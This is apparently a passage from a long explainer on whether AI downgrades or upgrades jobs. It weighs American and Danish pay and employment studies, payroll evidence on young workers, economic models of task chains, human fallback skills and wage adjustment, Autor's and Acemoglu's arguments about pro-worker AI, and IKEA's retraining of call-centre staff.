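AI can make a job more meaningful if it takes over the parts that people dislike. Ghia (2026) analysed ratings of 171 tasks by 202 workers and found that the more pointless a task seemed, the more workers wanted to hand it to AI and the less human oversight they thought it needed. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and can spend longer working out what a client wants. The engineer in Armstrong and Shah's interviews also gained a task he wanted when he began programming his own prototypes.

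These gains depend on what fills the time. A lawyer whose firm gives her twice as many clients may know each of them less well.

Employers may also want to automate different tasks than workers would. *But I Like Doing This!* (Gans, 2026) considers people who spend unpaid time on tasks they enjoy. For example, a claims assessor who likes talking to claimants may stay on the phone longer than her employer wants. If the employer pays by the hour and can set only a minimum time for each task, it can't limit her calls, so it has an extra reason to automate them. A salary that covers a suitable package of tasks can remove this motive.

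It is also not always obvious which tasks are dull. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a paper about robots, cites research on craft workers, for whom routine work is a chance to concentrate and develop skill. It recommends finding out how workers experience a task before automating it.

Partial automation may not affect a job's main source of meaning. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation reduces people's chances of achieving something at work. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that their claim is ambiguous and that its weak version is only that automation may reduce those chances. According to *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024), when AI does part of a task, the effect depends on what the worker still contributes and how much autonomy she has. If Eva let AI draft the routine letters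 and spent the time saved phoning patients who had bad news, she might well feel that she made more of a difference than before.

### What would test Gans's mechanism

To test this directly, researchers could show a random half of a hospital's letter-writers a demonstration of AI writing the letters, while everyone keeps writing them without AI. A short demonstration might be enough, since in the experiment by Cullen and colleagues a two-minute video made workers less willing to share what they knew. The hospital would have to guarantee everyone's job for the length of the study, so that fear of dismissal didn't affect the answers.

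The researchers would then ask how much the letters help patients and, separately, how much worse off patients would be without the writer. If Gans is right, the demonstration should lower answers to the second question and leave answers to the first unchanged. The drop should also be larger among people the AI impressed. If both answers fell equally, the demonstration might just have made people like their work less.

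The hospital could measure the lost meaning in money by asking each writer for the lowest pay she would accept for another month of the same work, and making her answer binding. Wage records would be harder to interpret, because lost meaning raises the pay people require while being easier to replace lowers the pay they can get. The study should also run for at least a year, since people may get used to the machine, as the participants in Noy and Zhang's experiment got used to ChatGPT.

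## What do pay and employment data show so far?

Economists first looked for the effects of AI in pay and employment, which governments measure more regularly than anything else about jobs. Their results conflict. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) reports that real pay has dropped in the American occupations that use AI most, with no clear change in employment. This is close to what we would expect if AI were downgrading jobs without cutting headcount. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tracks workers in Denmark and finds that AI has changed their tasks but not their pay or hours. American payroll records show employers hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI.

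### What the statistics can detect

The Current Population Survey, the main American employment survey, interviews about 60,000 households a month. It measures overall employment well, but it reaches very few people of a given age in a given occupation.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also surveys 1.1 million workplaces and publishes average pay for about 830 occupations. These averages can change even when no individual's pay does. Suppose an occupation has 80 experienced workers on $40 an hour and 20 beginners on $20, for an average of $36. If employers stop replacing beginners who leave and only 10 remain, the average rises about 5%, to $37.78, although nobody got a raise. At the insurer, the average would wrongly suggest a pay cut, since it fell by 27% although no incumbent took one. Only records that follow individuals can distinguish changes in pay from changes in the mix of workers,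 and they are harder to get.

Occupation codes don't record changes in duties. A translator who now spends all day correcting machine drafts, known as post-editing, is still coded as a translator. Edlich and Slok's tables show that the number of American interpreters and translators rose by 2.3% between 2022 and 2024 while their average real pay fell by 2.0%. Those figures don't show how many of them had switched to post-editing.

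The US government is slow to update its official lists of the tasks in each job, so they can miss recent changes. Most measures of AI exposure start from such a list and estimate how many of the tasks AI can do or already does. If an accountant now spends her mornings reviewing an AI system's reconciliations, the measure may record that AI does reconciliations but miss her new task of reviewing them.

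Surveys of working conditions fill part of the gap. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces*, which draws on the 2024 round of its European Working Conditions Survey, linked algorithmic management software to heavier workloads and more time pressure. But the survey takes place only every few years and samples different people each time, so it can't show whether a particular person's job got worse after her employer bought an AI system. The 2024 round also came too early to capture much use of AI agents.

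### Lower pay in the most exposed American occupations

Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, studied 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025. They measured exposure to AI by observed use rather than by what AI could do. The measure came from two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, who had used records of conversations with the company's AI model, Claude, to estimate the share of each occupation's tasks that people were doing with it, giving important tasks more weight. Edlich and Slok called an occupation highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 out of 1. Only 11 did, and they employ about 5.8 million people.

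Edlich and Slok then used difference-in-differences to compare these occupations with the others before and after the start of 2023. Real pay in exposed occupations fell by 6.7 log points relative to the rest, or about 6.5% (95% confidence interval about 3% to 10%). The fall was largest in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, at 10.7 log points, and the best-paid quarter showed no clear effect. They found no significant effect on employment overall. They suggest that employers are taking the gains from AI by holding down wages instead of cutting staff, and they estimate that this costs workers $28 billion a year.

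If that were right, it would be the most direct statistical evidence for the downgrading claim. There are several reasons to doubt it.

Edlich and Slok describe the result as slower wage growth, but their regression uses the level of wages. It compares average pay in 2023–2025 with average pay in 2015–2022, and the midpoints of those periods are five and a half years apart. If pay in exposed occupations had fallen by 1.2% a year relative to other occupations since 2015, the regression would show a fall of about 6.6% even if that trend had not changed in 2023.

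Edlich and Slok's figures for each occupation suggest that the gap opened only a little when AI arrived. Between 2022 and 2024, average real pay fell by 0.9% in the 11 exposed occupations and rose by 0.4% across all 321 occupations, a gap of 1.3 percentage points. The rest of the 6.7 points would have to come from 2025, from before 2022, or from the way the regression measures exposure. They acknowledge that the pandemic's aftermath may have affected their results.

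The estimate also depends heavily on the score above which Edlich and Slok count an occupation as exposed. With a cutoff of 0.4, the fall in pay is 1.9%. With a cutoff of 0.6, it is 1.7% and no longer statistically significant. They write that their main result lies between these two, but it is more than three times as large as either. A fall of 1.9% would reduce the $28 billion to about $8 billion.

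One possible explanation is that the main regression used the exposure score itself instead of sorting occupations into two groups. Edlich and Slok report a separate estimate for blue-collar work, which they could not have calculated from two groups because none of the 11 exposed occupations is blue-collar. If they did use the score, 6.7 is the predicted gap between an occupation that uses Claude for none of its tasks and one that uses it for all of them. No occupation scores above 0.75, and the gap between a typical exposed occupation and a typical other one would be about 3%.

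### Did employment really hold steady?

The finding of "no detectable effect" on employment is too imprecise to establish that headcount was unchanged, which is half of the downgrading claim. The estimate is a fall of 0.064 in logarithmic terms, with a standard error of 0.087, which is compatible with anything from a 21% fall to an 11% rise. In an industry that employs a million people, that range would run from 210,000 fewer jobs to 110,000 more.

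Edlich and Slok found statistically significant falls in employment in two subgroups, of about 27% in exposed service occupations and about 41% in the second-lowest quarter of occupations by pay. Neither figure is reliable, because testing eight subgroups gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one significant result by luck, and the service group contains few occupations. But the service group also had the largest statistically significant fall in pay, at 24.3 log points, so its numbers look more like a collapse in demand than like workers keeping jobs that had got worse.

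Sorting the 11 exposed occupations by what happened between 2022 and 2024 gives a more mixed picture than the average does.

| | Employment rose | Employment fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Real pay rose** | Market research analysts; medical records specialists | Customer service representatives; data entry keyers |
| **Real pay fell** | Database architects; financial analysts; software testers | Computer programmers; medical transcriptionists; statistical assistants; sales representatives in wholesale and manufacturing |

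Only the three occupations in the bottom left fit the downgrading pattern, and financial analysts barely do, since their pay fell by just 0.2% while their number grew by 17%. Programmers' pay fell by 6% and their employment by 17%. Customer service representatives make up almost half of the workers in the 11 occupations. Their average pay rose by 2.6% while their number fell by 5.3%. That would happen if employers had cut the lowest-paid positions first, or if AI had taken over the easy calls and left work that needs more expertise.

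The wage regression gives each occupation the same weight, so the small group of statistical assistants, whose pay fell by 5.4%, counts as much as customer service representatives. Edlich and Slok also have no data on what workers produce or on employers' profits, so even if pay had clearly fallen, they couldn't tell whether employers had captured any gains from AI.

### New tasks and steady pay in Denmark

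Humlum and Vestergaard had much more data on each worker. They worked with Denmark's statistical agency to survey people in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect strongly, including software developers, accountants, journalists, office clerks and teachers. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and received about 25,000 full responses each time. The 2024 responses came from 7,000 workplaces. They linked the responses to tax-based records of each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

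Chatbots were already common. About 43% of employers encouraged workers to use them, and only 6% banned them. When employers encouraged use, bought a system and trained people, 28% of workers used a chatbot every day and 93% had tried one at work, compared with 41% when employers did nothing.

Some workers had also taken on entirely new tasks because of AI. This was true of about 8% of chatbot users whose employers hadn't promoted the tools, and roughly twice that share where employers had. Humlum and Vestergaard sorted workers' descriptions of these tasks and found that 35% involved reviewing AI output or checking that AI was used ethically and within the rules. Another 42% involved producing material with AI, such as drafting and prompting, and about a quarter involved fitting AI into the workplace. Software developers described tuning coding assistants with examples from their projects,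 and lawyers described writing policies on AI use.

Some of the new work fell on people who didn't use AI. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of AI, mostly from dealing with students who used it.

Changes like these would turn a job into an operator role if they went far enough. In most cases they had not, since most users reported no new tasks. About 85% of users put at least some of the time they saved into other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks.

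Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbot use on recorded earnings, hourly wages or hours, and they could rule out an average change of more than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for daily users, people who saved more than an hour a day, and people with new AI-related tasks. Among users, 97.7% said that chatbots had not affected what they earned. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them did earn about 9% more than similar people who neither used chatbots nor had an employer that encouraged it, and other users earned about 4% more. But both groups of users had earned more before ChatGPT existed, and the estimates allow for that.

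Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also employed people for as many hours as before and kept their existing staff at the same rate as other workplaces. So in Denmark, at least until the end of 2024, AI had reorganised work without the pay cuts that the downgrading claim predicts. The data don't show whether workers had less discretion, but users whose employers encouraged chatbots reported larger benefits, including greater job satisfaction, than other users.

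Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers', and they tended to move into occupations that paid better. The pattern was strongest among people who became IT support specialists and, to some extent, office clerks. It was absent in occupations that require years of formal training, such as teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may help newcomers with expertise they lack, but they can't rule out that people who had just changed jobs found chatbots more useful. If chatbots did make entry easier, that benefited the people who changed occupation, though easier entry can also make workers easier to replace.

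### How both studies could be right

Edlich and Slok compare occupations exposed to AI with other occupations, while Humlum and Vestergaard compare AI users with non-users in the same occupation.

Suppose AI makes every programmer easier to replace, including those who never use it, and all programmers' pay falls by 6%. Comparing programmers' pay with pay in other occupations would show the fall, but comparing programmers who use AI with those who don't would miss it, because pay fell by the same percentage in both groups. Economists call the part of the effect that the second comparison misses the "missing intercept".

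Humlum and Vestergaard think the missing part is small. They argue that firms that adopt AI can affect other firms' workers only by changing their own hiring or pay, and they found no such changes. This argument is weaker if employers can bargain harder merely because they could adopt AI, since that would affect workers everywhere at once. But the 11 occupations' share of Denmark's total hours and earnings held steady at about 20%. If everyone in them had taken a 6% pay cut while working the same hours, their share of earnings would have dropped to about 19%. And 99.5% of people who didn't use chatbots said AI had not affected their earnings. A hidden fall of that size in Denmark therefore looks unlikely.

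Another difference is that Humlum and Vestergaard followed individuals, while Edlich and Slok used the average pay of whoever held the job each year. Like the insurer, Danish employers could have been hiring lower-paid recruits to replace people who left, which would not affect the pay of those who stayed. But total wage bills at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also held steady, so this had not happened on a large scale by the end of 2024.

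The remaining differences are in time and place. The American data run a year longer, into a period when AI systems could do far more without help. The occupations also differ, with teachers and lawyers in the Danish group and data entry keyers and medical transcriptionists in the American group. Danish wage-setting may protect some workers, although Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect even in occupations such as software development, where people negotiate their own pay.

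The Danish study is the much stronger of the two because its data show who uses AI and follow the same people before and after. It is good evidence that chatbots had not lowered their users' pay by 2024. It can't show how AI agents have affected pay since then, and the American estimates are too fragile to show this either.

### Fewer openings for young workers

The strongest evidence that employment has fallen is for people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do or speed up.

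Overall, they found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for the whole sample. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The two exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

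The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in the jobs were no more likely than before to leave or be dismissed. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people mostly used Claude to do tasks for them, and held up where people mostly used it to help them do the tasks themselves.

This is a problem for the simple form of the downgrading claim. If AI lowers the expertise a job requires, employers should be able to fill it with beginners, as the insurer did after three weeks' training. Instead, employers hired fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. That suggests experience has become more valuable in some jobs, which makes experienced workers harder to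 replace. But the new entrants to an easier job could be older people who switch occupations, as some of the Danish chatbot users did.

Pay has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear link between AI exposure and the starting pay of young recruits. In exposed jobs, starting pay rose slightly faster for older recruits, while pay rose slightly more slowly for people who stayed with the same employer. These small differences are the opposite of the pattern in the claims-office example, where starting pay fell first.

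This result has two limitations. The records cover only base pay, leaving out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed occupations. An average across exposed jobs could also hide rises in some and falls in others. Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job postings found that pattern when it separated jobs by whether AI could do the hard tasks or the easy ones.

### Is AI the cause?

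Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. Critics have proposed several other causes.

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that rates affect employment in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in jobs exposed to AI. In the August data, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers is about 18 percentage points whether or not they control for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept growing after rates peaked. Leaving out technology firms and computing jobs makes little difference.

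Controlling for education makes a bigger difference. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the control halves the gap to about 9 points, which is only marginally significant. It is hard to know which figure to prefer. The control may be needed because the pandemic disrupted the education of people who have graduated since, which could have hurt them even without AI. But it may also remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks.

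The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. Young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, but that advantage had been shrinking since mid-2020. By November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, they were back to roughly their 2018–2019 position. The decline then continued for another 17 points, which a return to normal doesn't explain.

The payroll sample also may not represent the country, because it contains few very small firms and a large share of exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the employment gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large government survey, where the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the difference between the two sources is concentrated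 in education, health care and public administration.

The most direct challenge comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment had also declined in several exposed occupations, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. From the margin of error, they calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of jobs. Some employers might have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do the work later, which a comparison based on adoption would miss. Unless that happened, something other than AI caused most of the Danish decline up to 2024.

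Anthropic's position combines McCrory's argument that AI has not materially raised US unemployment with the finding that entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations have seen weaker employment growth. It states the second point in a discussion of economic policy, citing the ADP study and its own researchers' work. Both can be true because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and many who don't get a job in an exposed occupation find another one. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) includes a dashboard that tracks the gap by age and exposure every month, so a reversal or a spread to older workers should show up fairly soon.

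### One shock, two possible outcomes

Whether AI lowers pay or employment may depend more on how quickly wages adjust than on the technology. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a model for Anthropic that makes this explicit in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. The model is not a forecast, and they assign no probabilities to its scenarios.

In the model, AI can take over tasks only in "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. When it does, firms want fewer cognitive workers at the current wage. If the wage falls far enough, everyone keeps a job. Otherwise, firms lay off workers, who then have to search for work, often in an occupation they don't know.

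The number ξ (xi), between 0 and 1, sets how slowly wages adjust. Each year, the gap between the current wage and the wage that would keep everyone employed shrinks to ξ times its previous size. If ξ is 0, the wage adjusts at once, while if ξ is 0.9, only a tenth of the gap closes in a year.

The table is a simplified illustration, not a result from the model. In it, AI reduces demand so much that cognitive workers' pay would have to fall by 20% to keep them all employed, and 0.5% of the jobs are lost for every 1% by which pay remains too high. The illustration also leaves out moves to other occupations.

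| | Pay after 1 year | Jobs after 1 year | Pay after 3 years | Jobs after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible wages (ξ = 0) | −20% | no change | −20% | no change |
| Fairly flexible (ξ = 0.5) | −10% | −5% | −17.5% | −1.25% |
| Rigid (ξ = 0.9) | −2% | −9% | −5.4% | −7.3% |

The same shock looks like pure downgrading in the top row and like mass layoffs in the bottom row. Employment data alone would not show the downgrading, and pay data for people still in work would not show most of the layoffs.

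The realistic row depends on which workers are being considered. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who stay in their jobs, which suggests a value near 0.9 for them. New recruits' pay adjusts much faster, and people who lose their jobs typically earn 10–20% less in their next one. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.5 for all their scenarios, partly because they think employers are more willing to cut pay after a large and lasting shock. The scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, how widely people use it and how hard it is for displaced workers to find other work.

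| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Economic output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment, compared with mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
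| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers face both lower pay and high unemployment. In the substantial scenario, they earn only 0.3% less than they would have without AI, while pay elsewhere rises by 5.9%. A study that compares occupations, like Edlich and Slok's, would misleadingly show their pay falling by about 6%, even though nearly all of that gap came from other people's raises.

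The model leaves out most of what the downgrading claim is about. In it, everyone in a group earns the same wage, jobs have no particular mix of tasks, and no one becomes easier to replace. Pay falls only because firms need less cognitive work. So if pay did fall in exposed occupations while headcount held steady, the cause could be lower demand for cognitive work rather than workers becoming interchangeable. Data on starting pay, training times and the pay gap between experienced and new staff would help distinguish the two explanations.

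McCrory said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the scenarios are "not predetermined". They barely differ before 2028. Korinek and colleagues point out that the small effects in the data so far are consistent with both AI's impact staying modest and the very beginning of the extreme scenario.

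## What decides whether an employer upgrades or downgrades a job?

National figures average over many employers, who can use the same AI system in different ways. One insurer might have its assessors approve drafts for $22 an hour, while another might give its assessors the disputed claims it used to send to lawyers. Economists have begun to model the costs of each choice.

### Dividing the work into jobs

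In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or let AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, called a chain, and a person then checks only the final output. For example, AI might fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, while a data scientist reads only the report.

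When AI does a chain of steps, it can take over some that people do better. Suppose a piece of work has three steps, AI gets each one right 90% of the time, and each check takes a worker 10 minutes. If a check fails, the AI tries again, so a step done by AI takes her about 11 minutes on average. She can do the middle step by hand in 5 minutes. If she does that step and AI does the other two, with a check after each, the work takes her about 27 minutes. But if AI does all three steps and she checks only the end result, it takes her about 14 minutes, even though the AI fails more often and she is quicker at the middle step.

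The employer also decides how to divide the work between people. In the model, pay rises with every skill a job requires, and the employer pays that rate for every hour, including the hours spent on easy work. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor who wipes the board at a professor's rate of pay. A cleaner would be cheaper, but the lecture would have to stop while the professor found one and explained what to do. The cost of a job is

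(sum of the skills it needs) × (time spent on its tasks + time spent handing the work on).

The next example applies numbers from the paper to a hypothetical insurance claim. Each point of skill adds $10 an hour to pay.

| Task | Skill points | Hours | Hours to hand over afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate the claim | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Write the decision | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Negotiate with the claimant | 2 | 2 | – |

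An investigation is slow to hand over because the investigator has to explain everything she found. The table below shows what a claim costs under each division of the work, with the cheapest in bold. In the last two columns, AI investigates and a person checks its work. Checking takes one point of skill, and handing over the investigation still takes three hours.

| Division of the work | Handovers free | Handovers take time | AI investigates, check takes 1 hour | AI investigates, check takes 15 minutes |
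|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate jobs | **$90** | $185 | **$105** | $97.50 |
| One person investigates and writes, another negotiates | $160 | **$180** | $110 | **$95** |
| One person investigates, another writes and negotiates | $150 | $240 | $160 | $152.50 |
| One person does everything | $300 | $300 | $200 | $170 |

Splitting the work saves the insurer from paying an investigator's rate for writing, but it adds handovers. Before AI, the insurer spends least by having one person investigate and write at $40 an hour. If checking the AI takes as long as investigating did, the insurer splits the job into two that pay $10 an hour each. If checking takes 15 minutes, the insurer keeps the job as broad as before but halves its pay to $20 an hour.

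Pay falls in this example because checking takes less skill than investigating. Checking can also take more skill, as it did for the staff who assemble regulatory applications at Bristol Myers Squibb in the MIT company study, and in that case pay would rise under the model.

Demirer and colleagues do not predict whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower, because it lowers the cost to employers of both handovers, which favours narrower jobs, and idle skill, which favours broader ones. In their data, the steps people give to AI tend to sit next to each other in a workflow, which supports the part of the model about chains. They have not tested the part about redrawing jobs, because they think too little time has passed for employers to reorganise. Using a different model, *Organizing Intelligence* finds that changes in the size and staffing of firms can reverse a technology's direct effect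 on wages.

### Keeping people in practice

An employer that needs workers to take over when its AI fails also has to consider what those workers will be able to do next year. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI outperforms its workers when it functions but sometimes fails, leaving a worker to do the task alone. The firm decides how much of the work to route through the worker. Involving her lowers output now but maintains the skill the firm may need later.

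More reliable AI makes that skill harder to keep up. With the paper's illustrative rates of learning and forgetting, a worker whose AI fails 45% of the time keeps her skill steady if 57% of the work goes through her. If the AI fails only 5% of the time, 92% of the work must go through her, because she gets so little practice from its failures. The firm also has less reason to pay for that practice, since it will rarely need her to step in.

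If workers can't leave, the firm wants them to be just good enough to take over. It gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they improve fastest and their improvement adds least to the wage bill. If workers can move to a similar employer, firms compete for them by offering jobs that teach them something, since Singh and colleagues assume that pay for a given level of skill is about the same everywhere. Firms then tend to give practice to workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, because involving them reduces output only slightly and they benefit most from extra skill. Competition between employers might therefore protect an experienced engineer's job while leaving recruits to approve drafts.

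It can also reduce practice overall, because a firm loses part of its investment when a trained worker leaves. In one of the paper's examples, one of two identical firms ends up keeping its workers fully involved, while the other doesn't involve them at all. The firm that does no training earns more (7.73 per worker versus 7.47) because it later benefits from skills the other firm paid for.

These results are theoretical, but some employers already protect employees' chances to practice their skills. Singh and colleagues cite Shell, which requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI.

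### Autor's case for wider expertise

Employers could also use AI to give people harder work than they could do before. Autor (2024) argues for this from history in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*. Factories destroyed the value of artisans' skills, but industry later needed machinists, typists and bookkeepers who could follow demanding procedures. Computers then took over much of that work and made the judgement of doctors, lawyers and other professionals more valuable. Autor thinks AI could reverse the change computers brought by supporting judgement, so that people with less training could make some of the decisions now reserved for professionals. He calls this "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable".

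His main example is the nurse practitioner, a nurse with a master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The number in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median pay reached $125,900. AI had little to do with these changes. Nurses and doctors created the occupation in the 1960s because primary care doctors were scarce. They had to set up training programmes and change the rules on who may practise medicine, against opposition from the American Medical Association. Electronic records later helped nurse practitioners make better decisions.

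For evidence about AI, Autor cites the early version of the customer-support study, in which new agents with an AI assistant reached the level of experienced agents in three months instead of ten. Fewer of them quit, perhaps because customers were less hostile. In a radiology experiment, the AI was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of the radiologists, but it did not improve their diagnoses. The radiologists often overruled it when it was confident and deferred to it when it was unsure. Autor concludes that using AI well is a skill that takes training.

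Autor's argument depends on AI being good enough to guide a nurse but not to replace her. He doubts that tools will let untrained people do high-stakes work, and compares AI to a video on rewiring a house, which helps an electrician but endangers an amateur. But the range of work that needs a trained person can shrink quickly. In 2024, Autor used the slow progress of self-driving cars to show how hard it is for machines to handle unpredictable surroundings. Two years later, he and two co-authors wrote that driverless taxis were spreading across American cities.

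Opening expert work to more people can upgrade one occupation and downgrade another. If nurses take on more diagnosis, they gain pay and responsibility, and patients may pay less. Doctors lose part of their monopoly, as Autor wants, and may earn less unless they can move to harder cases. If AI later lets people with a few months' training make the same diagnoses, nurses will face the same problem.

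### What counts as pro-worker AI

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) try to separate the uses of AI that help workers from those that don't. They define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

They illustrate the definition with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay in the United States is $79,000:

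- The Automator tells "any kid with a screwdriver" what to do next. Mechanics' pay falls, even if airlines hire more of them.
- The Assistant suggests tests and repairs to trained mechanics, and helps them with rare faults. It also lets novices compete with experienced colleagues, so some mechanics may lose.
- Liftoff teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Almost nobody does this work yet, so hardly anyone loses.

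A mechanic who uses the Automator is very close to a fungible AI operator. Acemoglu and colleagues call only Liftoff unambiguously pro-worker, because it creates new expert tasks instead of redistributing existing ones.

They argue that markets supply too little AI of this kind, partly because making workers replaceable can be profitable even when it is wasteful. Suppose a product earns a firm $100 million a year before wages, and the firm's specialized staff can bargain for $60 million of that. The firm could install a system that works less well and cuts earnings to $90 million, but lets it hire cheaper staff for $40 million. The owners' share rises from $40 million to $50 million, although the firm produces $10 million less. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere. This adds a wasteful case to the account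 by Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, in which standardizing work raises output at the firms that choose it.

AI companies have reasons to favour automation. They already sell it to businesses, start-ups build what AI companies might buy, and many developers see a machine that outperforms people at everything as the goal of their field. The US also taxes firms more heavily for hiring people than for investing in software. But Acemoglu and colleagues have no measure of how much pro-worker AI is missing, and they call their assessment informal. In the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they say only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment".

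The economist Joshua Gans objects in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that expertise is valuable because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people expertise will tend to make it less valuable. Education does the same. People who could read earned more when few others could, but nobody concludes that universal schooling was bad for workers. He also complains that the paper's nine policy proposals, which range from tax reform to weaker licensing, don't follow from any particular market failure.

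His comparison with education is a good argument against judging a tool by what happens to the pay of people already in the job. The complaint about market failure is less persuasive, because the profitable but wasteful system is a specific case where an employer's interest differs from everyone else's. That case is a reason to discourage automation that mainly shifts money from workers to owners, but it doesn't show which AI tools a government should subsidise.

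It may not be possible to classify the tools before employers use them. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI assistant that coaches cleaners at a Pacific Northwest social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. It explains how to remove a stain, for example, and uses images to confirm that the cleaner has finished the job. Amazon's Flex app gives delivery drivers work, monitors them and can end their access to it. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two tools use much the same technology and differ in what the employer wants from them. They can't say whether other employers would find the cleaners' assistant more profitable as a monitoring system.

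### IKEA's call centres

IKEA is the best-known example of an employer that upgraded jobs after automating part of them. Ingka Group, its largest franchisee, introduced a customer-service bot called Billie in 2021. By June 2023 Ingka had trained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design advisers, according to Cyprus Mail's *IKEA bets on remote interior design as AI changes sales strategy* (2023). Customers in Britain could pay £25 for a 45- to 60-minute video call and a list of suggested products, or £125 for three consultations about a workspace, with a floor plan and 3D images.

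The idea came from the calls that Billie couldn't handle. PYMNTS's *IKEA Turned 8,500 Call Agents Into Design Consultants* reports that the bot dealt with about 47% of enquiries by 2023, and that many of the remaining customers wanted help designing a room. Ingka saw this as demand for a new service. The insurer in the first section needed extra work of this kind to keep all 100 of its assessors.

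*Inside Ikea's big bet on humans in the age of AI* (Zillman, 2026), published in Fortune, describes the company as remaking its workforce instead of replacing it. The trade publication CX Today, drawing on Fortune's reporting, says Billie now helps 74% of the customers who use it. It adds that IKEA's remote-sales centres brought in €1.25 billion in the last financial year, up from €1.08 billion.

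These figures cover training, enquiries and sales, not pay, discretion or turnover, so they cannot show that the new jobs are better than the old ones. The 8,500 figure dates from 2023 and counts people who had been trained, whether or not they still work there. When a reporter asked that year whether AI would reduce headcount, Ingka's people manager spoke only about the present, saying "That's not what we're seeing right now," according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

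Accounts also differ on what the retrained workers do. The 2023 reports describe all 8,500 as design advisers, but CX Today says they both sell designs and handle complex service queries. Trattner thinks the company's story hides a less attractive change. He argues that the people IKEA kept act as a check on the machine, dealing with whatever it got wrong or could not judge.

His description fits the design advisers less well than the people who take difficult service calls, because planning a kitchen doesn't mean correcting something Billie said. But even the people on those calls have to solve the customer's problem themselves, which is harder than approving a draft. The quality of their jobs depends more on whether they have the time and authority to solve it than on whether a bot answered first.

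The design job could also have drawbacks. A £25 fee covers little more than the adviser's time, so most of the profit probably comes from the furniture that customers buy afterwards. IKEA therefore has a reason to set sales targets, as banks did when their tellers began selling investments. An adviser may well prefer design work to answering delivery queries if she can take an hour to plan a room properly, but she might not if she has to follow a script and sell a sofa on every call.

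### Taxi drivers and translators

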